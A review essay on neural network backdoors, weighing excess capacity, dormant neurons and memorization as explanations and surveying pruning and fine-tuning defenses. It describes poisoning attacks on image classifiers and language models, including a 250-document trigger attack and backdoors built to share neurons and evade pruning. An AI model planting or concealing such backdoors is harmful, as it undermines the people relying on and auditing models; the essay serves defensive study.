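# Excess capacity, dormant neurons and memorization as explanations of neural network backdoors

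## What the excess-capacity explanation claims

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network behaves as its user expects, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning, which means interfering with training, most often by adding doctored examples to the data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, says in its glossary of attacks on machine learning that a trigger has to be rare in normal use. A common trigger would disrupt the network's normal operation and make users suspicious.

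Researchers often attribute the success of backdoor attacks to the size of modern networks. They argue that a large network has more capacity than it needs to fit the clean data, and that it uses the spare capacity to learn the trigger. This explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims that need separate evidence.

### A traffic sign and a string of gibberish

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2019), in *BadNets*, attacked a network that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a small picture, about the size of a Post-it note, onto training images of stop signs and relabelled those images as speed-limit signs. They trained a separate network for each of three pictures (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower). These networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs bearing the picture as speed-limit signs. On clean images, their average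 accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on clean images. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Each doctored image in such an attack is a poisoned example, which is a training example that carries the trigger and the label or output the attacker wants. The poison fraction is the share of the training data that is poisoned, though some studies count the share within a single class. An attacker wants a high attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output, and high clean accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. Researchers measure both on inputs that were not used in training.

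Language models are open to the same attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch on text that included a few poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, followed by a trigger string and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A model with 13 billion parameters learned from 250 such documents to produce gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, or 0.00016% of the training data.

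Gibberish has no single correct label, so Souly and colleagues measured how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, so the usual metrics apply. The attack success rate is the share of triggered outputs that switch to German, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English. They also tried strings that resembled the trigger, to test how specific the backdoor was to the exact trigger.

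### Neurons, channels and feature directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function φ. Layer *i* computes a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i), where the vector a_i holds the outputs of the layer's neurons, called activations. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) calls a neuron active when its output is above zero and dormant when its output is zero. In practice, researchers average a neuron's output over many clean inputs and also count the neuron as dormant if the average is close to zero.

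Pruning removes neurons or weights from a trained network. The image networks in the early backdoor studies were convolutional, which means that a small block of weights, the filter, slides across the image, and its outputs at all positions make up one channel. All the neurons in a channel share a filter, so it makes sense to remove them together, and this is what Liu and colleagues mean by pruning a neuron. Fine-tuning trains the network further from its existing weights, here usually on clean data. Both methods began as engineering tools and serve as defences, but they can also be used as experiments. If removing a group of neurons disables a backdoor and leaves clean accuracy unchanged, the backdoor depended on that group and the clean task did not.

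A network can represent a property of the input without giving it its own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, meaning a fixed pattern of outputs across many neurons that grows stronger as the property does. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. A layer can therefore represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. The features interfere, because one active feature looks like faint traces of others, but the interference is small when few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network represented only the two most important. When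 each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. They thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks, but Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, have since found strong superposition in four families of open language models. A layer may therefore have room for a backdoor trigger even if clean data uses all of its neurons.

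### Capacity and the random-label experiment

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) informally defines capacity as how flexible a class of models is in fitting any possible training sample. A network is overparameterized when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit its clean training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the capacity of such networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. No rule connects a picture to a random label, so a network can fit such data only by memorizing the labels.

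The networks memorized the random labels. On CIFAR-10, one with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training images and 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. With true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% and 85.75%. On ImageNet, a far larger collection, a bigger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Training on random labels took longer than training on true labels by only a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labelling of *n* inputs of *d* numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that is a little over 100,000 parameters, about a sixteenth of what their network had.

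Zhang and colleagues use the term effective capacity for the set of functions that training can reach. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that ordinary training reached the random labellings in the experiment, so it is not limited to a few simple functions among all those the network can express. A backdoored network differs from these networks because it must also learn the clean task. Zhang and colleagues came closer to that case when they randomized only some of the labels. The networks fitted every training example at every level of corruption, and test error rose steadily as the corruption grew. The networks were learning the remaining pattern and storing the noise alongside it.

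Parameter count is a rough measure of capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of sine curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter but infinite capacity on the standard measure. The count is more useful within one family of networks. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random strings and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of transformers (the architecture behind most language models) fitting random labels. Storage grew roughly in line with size in both studies, but the rates differ too much to apply one study's rate to the other's models.

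These figures also make "overparameterized" a poor description of language models. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model of that size trained on around 7 terabytes of text, so it cannot have stored its data the way the image networks stored random labels. In their experiments on real text, models memorized until their capacity was full and then shifted towards learning reusable patterns. If the explanation is to cover language models, excess capacity has to mean the ability to fit extra behaviour without changing behaviour on clean data, which is a weaker sense than having space left over after memorizing everything.

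### Four claims in one explanation

Liu and colleagues stated the explanation most clearly. They reasoned that a backdoored network must have had "spare learning capacity" because it misbehaves on triggered inputs but still behaves normally on clean ones. They identified that capacity with neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, and proposed removing those neurons as a defence. Later work often treats this reasoning as settled. For instance, *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) introduces backdoors by describing an attacker who exploits the target's overparameterization, which it describes as "excessive learning ability", to force the target to learn the trigger.

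The least doubtful part of the excess-capacity explanation is that one network can hold both the clean behaviour and the attacker's. Gu and colleagues described an ideal attack as two parallel networks, one that classifies the input and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. An attacker who cannot change the architecture has to find weights that make a single network do both jobs. The claim would be false for a given network and task if no setting of the weights gave both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. A failed attack doesn't establish this, since the attacker may simply have trained badly. A successful attack shows that the claim is true for that network, but doesn't explain why the network had room for a backdoor. The claim becomes informative when it distinguishes, in advance, problems that have room for a backdoor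 from problems that have none. Manoj and Blum (2021) defined memorization capacity for this purpose in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*.

The claim about location is more specific: the trigger is stored in neurons that are idle on clean data. Gu and colleagues did report neurons that seemed dedicated to the trigger, and idle neurons do exist. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied body of text. *Aurora* (2026) describes a more recent open model, Rnj-1, which has many dead neurons in its early layers but fewer than 0.1% in any layer beyond the tenth. Almost all of the dead neurons were dead on mathematics, code and ordinary prose alike, so they were not specialized for a particular subject.

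Evidence that a network has spare capacity does not show that backdoors use it. The claim that backdoors reside in dormant neurons would be weakened if a backdoor survived the removal of every neuron that is dormant on clean inputs, or if the neurons whose removal weakens the backdoor were also active on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues noted that a backdoor might work without dormant neurons. It could suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or it could activate a shared neuron more strongly than clean inputs do, since a ReLU output has no upper limit. Even a neuron that responds only to the trigger in a backdoored network may have become that way during poisoned training. Showing that it was spare beforehand would require examining the network before the attack, or an otherwise identical network trained on clean data.

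A third idea is that the network stores the trigger as it would a mislabelled photograph, as a memorized exception to what it has otherwise learned. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) infers from networks' ability to fit random labels that poisoning by changed labels depends on memorization. The inference is loose because "memorization" has two senses here. A network that has memorized random labels does no better than chance on new images, whereas a backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it works on inputs the network has never seen. In *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish memorizing a sample, which means retaining a whole training example, from memorizing an element, which means tying one recurring part of many examples, such as the odd word "tf", to an output. They class backdoors in language models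 as element memorization. It is hard to see how that differs from learning a simple rule.

The form claim is therefore meaningful only if it is about whole examples. That version can be tested with a memorization score, which measures how much the model's chance of fitting a training example falls when the trainer leaves that example out. A one-off exception should score high because the model can't learn it from any other example. Low scores for poisoned examples would count against the claim, since they would mean the model can predict each one from the rest.

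The remaining claim, about dose, is that the more spare capacity a network has, the easier it is to backdoor. *SoK* (2023), an evaluation of triggers in image classification, states, "Large models with big capacities are more vulnerable to backdoor attacks." *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a case study from the insurance industry, reasons that a complex model may be able to memorize very small patterns. One test is to vary the size of the model while holding the trigger, the clean data and the training procedure fixed. If larger models needed at least as many poisoned examples as smaller ones to reach the same attack success rate, that would count against the claim. However, size is only a proxy for spare capacity, and larger models may also need fewer examples to learn anything, malicious or not. A cleaner test would keep the model fixed and make the clean task harder, which should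 leave less capacity for the trigger. The dose claim can also be false while the existence claim is true, because a trigger may need so little capacity that even a small network has enough, and adding more would make no difference.

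## Dormant neurons and the pruning defense

The claim that a trigger occupies idle neurons goes back to Gu and colleagues, who examined their backdoored networks and found parts that seemed only to detect the trigger. These parts were not in the same place in every network.

### Neurons that fired only for the trigger

One of the networks classified handwritten digits and had 16 filters in its first layer. Its trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner of the image, which is always dark in the clean data. The attack was meant to make the network output the next digit up, such as 4 for a triggered 3. The network failed to output the intended digit on only 0.56% of triggered images. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a clean network. Gu and colleagues plotted the first-layer filters and found some that appeared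 to be dedicated to the trigger.

The traffic-sign networks had no such filters. Gu and colleagues suggested that these networks detect the trigger over several layers, as they do other complex shapes, because a sticker on a road sign appears at many sizes and angles. For a network that misclassified any sign with a yellow square on it, they averaged the output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer over clean images and over triggered ones. Three distinct groups of neurons fired only when the trigger was present, and the trigger made no difference to the rest of the layer.

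They then tested whether these neurons mattered when a user downloads the backdoored US network, keeps its convolutional layers and retrains the remaining layers on Swedish signs. The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. A Swedish network built from a clean US network scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on triggered ones. The three groups of neurons still fired for the trigger, so Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of those neurons in the US network by a constant and repeated the Swedish retraining. Accuracy on triggered signs fell from 61.6% to 45.1% with a factor of 20, and to 30.8% with a factor of 100.

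That is good evidence that the neurons helped to cause the misbehaviour. But accuracy on clean signs fell too, to 68.3% and then 59.4%. Clean signs must therefore have contained at least a faint version of whatever these neurons detect, because otherwise multiplying the neurons' input weights would have changed nothing on clean signs. How active the neurons were beforehand is harder to determine, because the researchers multiplied the weights but not the biases. A neuron with a weighted input of 0.05 and a bias of −1 outputs zero, but multiplying its weights by 100 raises the weighted input to 5 and the output to 4. The neurons may therefore have been silent on clean signs until the researchers multiplied their weights.

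### Pruning from the quietest neuron up

Liu and colleagues took the dedicated neurons as support for their spare-capacity explanation. To check that the pattern was not peculiar to traffic signs, they reproduced three published attacks:

- A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one target person. It had 97.8% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate.
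- A speech network that recognized spoken digits answered with the next digit up when a certain noise was present. It had 99% clean accuracy and a 77% attack success rate.
- A traffic-sign network misclassified signs with a Post-it note on them. It had 85% clean accuracy and a 99.2% attack success rate. Any wrong class counted as a success here, so Liu and colleagues measured the rate as the proportional loss of accuracy between clean and triggered signs.

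Some neurons in the face network's last convolutional layer were again quiet on clean faces and active on triggered ones. The speech network showed the same pattern on clean and triggered inputs.

In the pruning defense of Liu and colleagues, the defender does not know the trigger but has some clean data. They run this data through the network, record each neuron's average output, and remove neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average. After each removal they measure accuracy on clean data again, and they stop when it has dropped by more than a set amount. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, reasoning that later layers encode features sparsely, so removing a neuron there has a larger effect.

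Pruning went through roughly three phases. At first it removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, and nothing changed. Then it removed neurons that only the trigger activated, and the attack success rate fell while clean accuracy held steady. Finally it began to remove neurons that clean inputs used, so clean accuracy fell and the procedure stopped. The attack success rate stayed high until pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, then dropped sharply.

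Pruning until clean accuracy had fallen by 4% cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The face result is close to ideal for the dormant-neuron account, since neurons that the clean task hardly needed were essential to the backdoor. The traffic-sign result is weaker evidence because more than a third of the effect survived. This suggests either that the backdoor relied partly on neurons that clean signs also used, or that the pruned network had become prone to misclassification.

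Even the face result concerns only the last convolutional layer. A neuron there computes its output from the layers before it, so it may respond only to sunglasses and still depend on earlier neurons that detect edges and dark patches in every face. Pruning that layer can disable the backdoor but reveals little about the earlier layers' part in it. The result also does not show that the pruned neurons were idle before the attack, although engineers had already found that they could prune a large share of the neurons in ordinary networks without losing accuracy.

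### Why fine-tuning should miss a dormant neuron

Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the backdoored networks on clean data without pruning them. They argued that this should often fail, because clean data produces no gradient to change a neuron that it never activates.

A single neuron can illustrate the argument. It computes h = ReLU(5p − 4), where *p* is the brightness of a trigger pixel, from 0 to 1. On a triggered image p = 1, so h = 1. The neuron connects to the score for the attacker's class with weight v = 10, so the trigger adds 10 to that score. On a clean image p = 0, so the ReLU's input is −4 and h = 0.

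Training adjusts each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss (the measure of the network's error) changes as that parameter changes. Write *w* for the input weight 5, *b* for the bias −4, *s* for the score of the attacker's class and *L* for the loss. The gradients are:

- ∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂s) · v · [wp + b > 0] · p
- ∂L/∂b = (∂L/∂s) · v · [wp + b > 0]
- ∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂s) · h

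The square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. On a clean image the condition fails and *h* is zero, so all three gradients are exactly zero. The neuron therefore stays as the attacker left it no matter how many clean images the defender uses, unless the training procedure also shrinks every weight a little at each step, as many do.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies only to the neuron, not the whole backdoor. Suppose the correct class scores 8 on a triggered image and the attacker's class scores 10. If fine-tuning makes the network more confident and raises the correct class's score to 12, the trigger stops working even though the neuron hasn't changed. Also, in a deep network, *p* would usually be the output of an earlier neuron rather than a raw pixel. Clean images may well activate that earlier neuron, and fine-tuning can then change the dormant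 neuron's input.

The zero-gradient argument fits only some of the paper's results. It can explain why fine-tuning barely reduced the traffic-sign backdoor's success rate, from 99.1% to 92.1%, and only partly reduced the speech backdoor's, from 77% to 43.5%. It doesn't explain why fine-tuning removed the face backdoor completely, from 100% to 0%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues had used the face network to illustrate dormant backdoor neurons, so fine-tuning should have helped least there.

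*Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 study of how to detect and remove backdoors, found the opposite for a similar network. It used the same face dataset and type of network, but the trigger was a white square instead of sunglasses. One pass of fine-tuning on a clean sample lowered the attack success rate only from 97.2% to 95.1%. The rate also stayed above 93% in three other networks backdoored by poisoning. Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned until the network stopped improving, so the amount of training, the trigger, or both may explain the different results. But if the backdoor neurons received no gradient at all, longer training should not have helped unless it weakened the backdoor by changing other parts of the network.

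The same experiment included two networks with a different kind of backdoor, made by retuning selected neurons in a finished network. One pass of fine-tuning on clean data cut the attack success rate from 99.9% to 10.9% in one network and from 97.6% to 0% in the other. *Neural Cleanse* suggests that this kind of backdoor depends on a few key neurons, so fine-tuning on clean inputs can disable it by resetting them, whereas poisoned training spreads its changes over all the layers. If so, the more concentrated backdoor was easier to remove, provided that the clean data activated the neurons it depended on.

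### Both behaviours in the same few neurons

Liu and colleagues next showed that a backdoor does not need its own neurons. They produced versions of all three networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same small part of the last convolutional layer. In the face network, about 84% of that layer's neurons stayed dormant on both kinds of input. In the other two, activity was confined to 3% to 15% of the neurons. Accuracy on clean inputs was within three percentage points of that of the earlier backdoored networks. The attack success rate was almost unchanged for faces and speech, and fell from 99% to 90% for traffic signs.

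Pruning no longer offered a good tradeoff between clean accuracy and protection against the backdoor. In the face network, the backdoor kept working until clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. In the speech network, lowering the attack success rate to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before for the same protection. In the traffic-sign network, clean accuracy fell while the backdoor stayed strong.

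The networks fit both behaviours into a small set of active neurons, and the backdoor did not use the many idle ones. A backdoor in these networks therefore does not need idle neurons. Liu and colleagues deliberately produced this overlap, so the experiment does not show what ordinary poisoning tends to do.

Liu and colleagues proposed two mechanisms for shared neurons, suppression and coding by strength. To see how suppression could work, suppose a neuron outputs 3 on every clean stop sign and supports the "stop" answer, and the trigger pushes its output down to 0. The backdoor then works by silencing a neuron that is among the most active on clean data, so a defender who prunes the least active neurons first will reach it among the last.

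A network can also encode the trigger in the strength of a shared neuron's output. Suppose this output, *h*, is about 2 on clean inputs and 10 on triggered ones, and that the correct class gets a score of *h* and the attacker's class a score of 2*h* − 6. At *h* = 2 the scores are 2 and −2, so the network answers correctly. At *h* = 10 they are 10 and 14, so it chooses the attacker's class. No neuron in this example is dormant on clean data. Pruning the shared neuron would disable the backdoor but also remove the evidence for the correct answer.

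Clean fine-tuning can at least update such neurons, because clean inputs activate them and their gradients are not zero. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the two defenses into fine-pruning, which prunes the dormant neurons first and then fine-tunes the rest. Pruning should remove a backdoor in dormant neurons, and fine-tuning should remove one in shared neurons. The table gives the attack success rates that Liu and colleagues reported.

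| Network | Version | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | original attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | shared neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | original attack | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | shared neurons | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | original attack | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | shared neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning worked well as a defense. It nearly eliminated the face and speech backdoors, greatly weakened the traffic-sign ones, and never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. The results give weaker support to the dormancy explanation. If dormancy protects a backdoor from fine-tuning, then fine-tuning alone should do better against the shared-neuron version of each network. It did so only for traffic signs, where the improvement was large. For faces the results were about the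 same for both versions, and for speech fine-tuning did slightly worse against the shared-neuron version.

Liu and colleagues were cautious about generalizing their results. All three networks were convolutional and used ReLU, which produces the exact zeros in the gradient argument. Many language models use smoother functions whose output approaches zero without reaching it, so their dormant neurons would receive very small gradients. They also noted that fine-tuning starts from the weights the attacker left. If those weights are near a good solution for clean data that still contains the backdoor, fine-tuning may converge to it.

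### Other reasons for fine-tuning to fail

The zero-gradient argument still appears in the literature, even after researchers measured the gradients. *BAN* (2024), which presents a method for detecting and removing backdoors, states that fine-tuning on clean data fails because clean data does not activate the backdoor.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images poisoned. The trigger was a second image blended faintly into the whole picture. They fine-tuned the network for 100 passes over a clean sample amounting to 5% of the training data, but the attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. To find out why, they ranked the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer by how much the trigger changed their output, then measured each neuron's gradient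 on the first batch of clean images. All the gradients were very small, and there was no significant difference between the two ends of the ranking. If the zero-gradient argument were the explanation, the neurons most affected by the trigger should have had much smaller gradients than the others.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the network's good fit to the clean data. Because the network already classifies the clean images correctly, training has few errors to correct and barely changes any neuron, whether or not it belongs to the backdoor. Although the measurement covers only one attack, one layer and one batch, it tests the relevant effect.

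The strength-coded neuron from the previous section shows how a good fit can protect a backdoor. On a clean input the two scores are 2 and −2, which gives the attacker's class a probability of 1.8% under the standard loss for classifiers. The gradient on the weight from the neuron to the attacker's class is that probability times the neuron's output, or about 0.036. If the network were undecided between the two classes, the gradient would be 1. Training still works against the backdoor, but the gradient is less than a twenty-fifth as large as in the undecided case, and it shrinks further as the network becomes more confident.

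*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark, gives some support to this account. It compared backdoored networks with poison fractions of 5% and 10%. Before any defense, the 5% network classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, and the 10% network classified 92%. Fine-tuning then changed the neurons' average outputs much less in the better-fitted network. Consistent with this, the attack success rate that remains after fine-tuning first rises and then falls as the poison fraction grows, so a heavily poisoned network can be easier to repair than a moderately poisoned one.

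Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found a similar divide and explained it differently. They tested four attacks on CIFAR-10. Against three of them, fine-tuning worked when the poison fraction was 10% or more and failed when it was 5% or less. With a small patch trigger and a poison fraction of 1%, fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate only from 100% to 99.83%. The boundary varies, since the blended backdoor that survived fine-tuning in Zhu and colleagues' experiment had a poison fraction of 10%.

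Min and colleagues then plotted the representations that the network passes to its final layer, reduced to two dimensions. The triggered images formed a separate cluster when 10% of the training data was poisoned, but were mixed with clean images of the attacker's chosen class at 1%. Retraining only the final layer broke the link between the trigger and that class at 10% but not at 1%. When they instead replaced the final layer with random weights and trained only the earlier layers, the patch trigger's success rate at 1% poisoning fell to 3.18%, and clean accuracy fell by about three points.

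In these experiments, the overlapping backdoors were the ones that survived. This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind fine-pruning, which holds that overlap with clean behaviour allows fine-tuning to repair a backdoor. The two kinds of overlap are not quite the same, because a plot of whole representations does not show which neurons clean and triggered images share. Two sets of images can form separate clusters while activating many of the same neurons to different degrees. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that fine-tuning on clean data will reliably remove a backdoor that shares neurons with clean behaviour.

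*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes the problem in terms of the network's weights as a whole. It followed four backdoored networks through fine-tuning on all the clean data available. The loss on clean data fell steadily, but the weights never left a region in which the backdoor still worked. Moving the weights further from their starting point weakened the backdoor with little effect on clean performance. Liu and colleagues had raised this possibility, which doesn't depend on any neuron being dormant.

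These accounts also suggest another explanation for fine-pruning's success. Besides deleting dormant neurons, removing most of a layer worsens the network's fit to clean data and moves its weights far from where the attacker left them, so the fine-tuning that follows has larger errors to correct. Fine-pruning could therefore remove a backdoor that was never in the dormant neurons. Experiments that compare only fine-tuning and fine-pruning can't distinguish the two explanations. Adding a control that prunes the same number of neurons at random before fine-tuning would help.

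### Fine-pruning on other networks

The most direct challenge to the dormant-neuron account is *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020). Garg had been a proponent of the account and had helped study the sunglasses attack in the original work. For the new paper, he and Veldanda trained the face network again with different settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. In the new network, clean inputs also activated the backdoor neurons. Fine-pruning left the attack success rate at 95.97%, although it had cut the rate to zero in the original network.

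With the same task and trigger, a change in ordinary training settings was enough to move the backdoor from dormant neurons into shared ones, so that network evaded pruning without being designed to. Veldanda and Garg searched through a range of settings to find such cases, so we can't infer from their result how common they are. But the result shows that the clean separation in the original face network depended partly on how Liu and colleagues happened to train it. Fine-pruning brought the attack success rate below 20% in only one of nine backdoored networks with various triggers. With a Post-it trigger on traffic signs, the attack success rate was still 99.69% after fine-pruning.

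Zhu and colleagues' results are more favorable to fine-pruning. They tested fine-tuning alone and fine-pruning against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, whose success rates averaged 95.7% beforehand. Fine-tuning alone lowered the average to 38.8%, and fine-pruning lowered it to 21.7%. Pruning first helped greatly against some triggers, such as the blended image, where it lowered the success rate from 82.2% to 8.3%. But it made the defense less effective against others. One attack that leaves the labels of its poisoned examples correct had a success rate of 10.8% after fine-tuning alone and 78.7% after fine-pruning. If backdoors generally sat in dormant neurons, removing those neurons first should not have weakened the defense.

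Attacks with correct labels also seem to resist pruning in spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) planted such backdoors and then pruned the least active neurons until clean accuracy had fallen by four points, without fine-tuning afterwards. In several cases the attack success rate did not change. The largest drops were 25 and 28 points, but these varied so much between training runs that the researchers attributed them to chance. They reason that an attacker who changes only the data cannot create a separate neuron for the trigger, so the network has to learn it with neurons that clean inputs already use. But Gu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also planted their backdoors through the training data and did find separate neurons, so this cannot be the whole explanation, and the correct labels may matter more.

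The difficulty of the clean task may also matter. *CatBack* (2025) attacked transformers that classify rows of tabular data, then pruned up to 90% of the neurons in their feed-forward layers before fine-tuning. For one type of transformer, this removed the backdoor on two-class tasks with fewer examples but failed on larger datasets. The researchers guess that representing a more complicated dataset takes more of the neurons. If so, pruning failed on the networks with the fewest idle neurons, which counts against the dormant-neuron account of backdoors.

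Some triggers work without any poisoning. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for such triggers in networks trained only on clean data. Fine-pruning had no effect on one class of them and only a slight effect on another. The researchers attribute these triggers to low-level features that the networks learn from normal data. If so, there are no separate backdoor neurons to prune, because the triggers exploit features that the clean task relies on. Poisoning could presumably strengthen a network's response to such features without recruiting any dormant neurons.

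The clean accuracy a defender loses in removing a backdoor can be a misleading measure of how much the backdoor overlaps with the clean task. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applied standard defenses, including fine-pruning, to networks that had no backdoor. Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, and by 0.28 points with all of it. A loss of a few points may therefore reflect a shortage of data for the repair rather than neurons shared by the trigger and the clean task.

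Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that someone with access to a current language model's weights can plant a backdoor in its dormant neurons by editing them directly. Evidence from image networks suggests that when a backdoor comes from poisoned training instead, which neurons carry it depends on the attack, the data and even the training settings. A neuron's activity on clean inputs is therefore an unreliable guide to its part in a backdoor, and later pruning methods rank neurons by other measures, such as how sensitive they are to small changes in their weights.

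## Where backdoors sit in image classifiers

Later defenses kept Liu and colleagues' idea of finding and removing the neurons behind a backdoor, but most stopped using dormancy to identify them. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) traces this work to a hypothesis that each component of a backdoored network serves either the main task or the backdoor. The newer methods rank neurons by how much the trigger changes their output, how easily small changes to their weights cause errors, how strongly they could react to a change in the image, or how large their weights are. A neuron can rank high on any of these measures and still be active on clean images.

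### Three properties that need not coincide

Researchers may suspect a neuron because it responds to the trigger, because the backdoor depends on it, or because clean classification does not depend on it. A neuron can have any one of these properties without the others.

Suppose the trigger raises neuron A's output from 0 to 5, but A's outgoing weights are almost zero. The backdoor would work without A, even though A responds to the trigger. Neuron B outputs 3 on every image, with or without the trigger, and this adds to the score of the attacker's class. Triggered images only just reach that class, so removing B stops the attack. Neuron C outputs 4 on most clean images, so it is not dormant, but the network can classify clean images without it because twenty other neurons carry the same information.

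Dormancy has a simple relation to only one of these properties, whether clean classification needs the neuron. Removing a neuron that outputs exactly zero on every clean image cannot change how the network classifies those images. But removing an active neuron can also leave those classifications unchanged, as neuron C shows. So a defense that removes a backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy has found neurons that clean classification can do without, though they may have been active on clean images.

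Comparing a neuron's output with and without the trigger shows whether the neuron responds to the trigger, but only pruning shows whether the backdoor or the clean task depends on that neuron. Most pruning studies remove many neurons at once, so their results don't show the effect of removing each one.

### How much the trigger changes a neuron's output

*Neural Cleanse* proposed pruning neurons according to how much the trigger changes their output. The defender does not know the trigger, so the method first searches, for each class, for the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to that class. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor, and the defender uses it as a stand-in for the trigger. The method then averages each neuron's output over clean images and over images with the stand-in added, and prunes neurons in order of the absolute difference between the two averages,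 largest first, until the backdoor no longer works.

The difference doesn't show whether a neuron was dormant before the trigger was added, which is what the dormancy account is about. A dormant neuron that goes from 0 to 8 and a busy one that goes from 2 to 10 both score 8. A high score therefore shows only that a neuron responds to the trigger.

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, tested this ranking on four ordinarily poisoned networks, two architectures each trained on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. The trigger was a small white square on 5% of the training images. They gave the defense the real trigger, so poor reconstruction could not explain any failure. In one traffic-sign network, pruning removed the backdoor completely and reduced clean accuracy by about 8%. Pruning failed in two of the other networks, where clean accuracy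 fell from the start while the attack success rate held up. Clean accuracy was below 40% before the backdoor disappeared.

In those two networks, clean classification therefore depended on the neurons that the trigger changed most, while the backdoor worked without them. This may be because a trigger also suppresses evidence for the correct class. For example, a neuron that supports "cat" gets a high score if its activation drops from 5 to 1 when the trigger is added to an image of a cat. Pruning that neuron makes the network worse at classifying clean cat images and does not protect triggered ones.

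The trigger clearly affected activations in a late layer of all four networks. When Tan and Shokri used these activations to split the training images with the attacker's label into two clusters, the clusters matched the division into clean and poisoned images almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.979 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. A layer can evidently represent the trigger distinctly even when the neurons that respond most to it are not spare.

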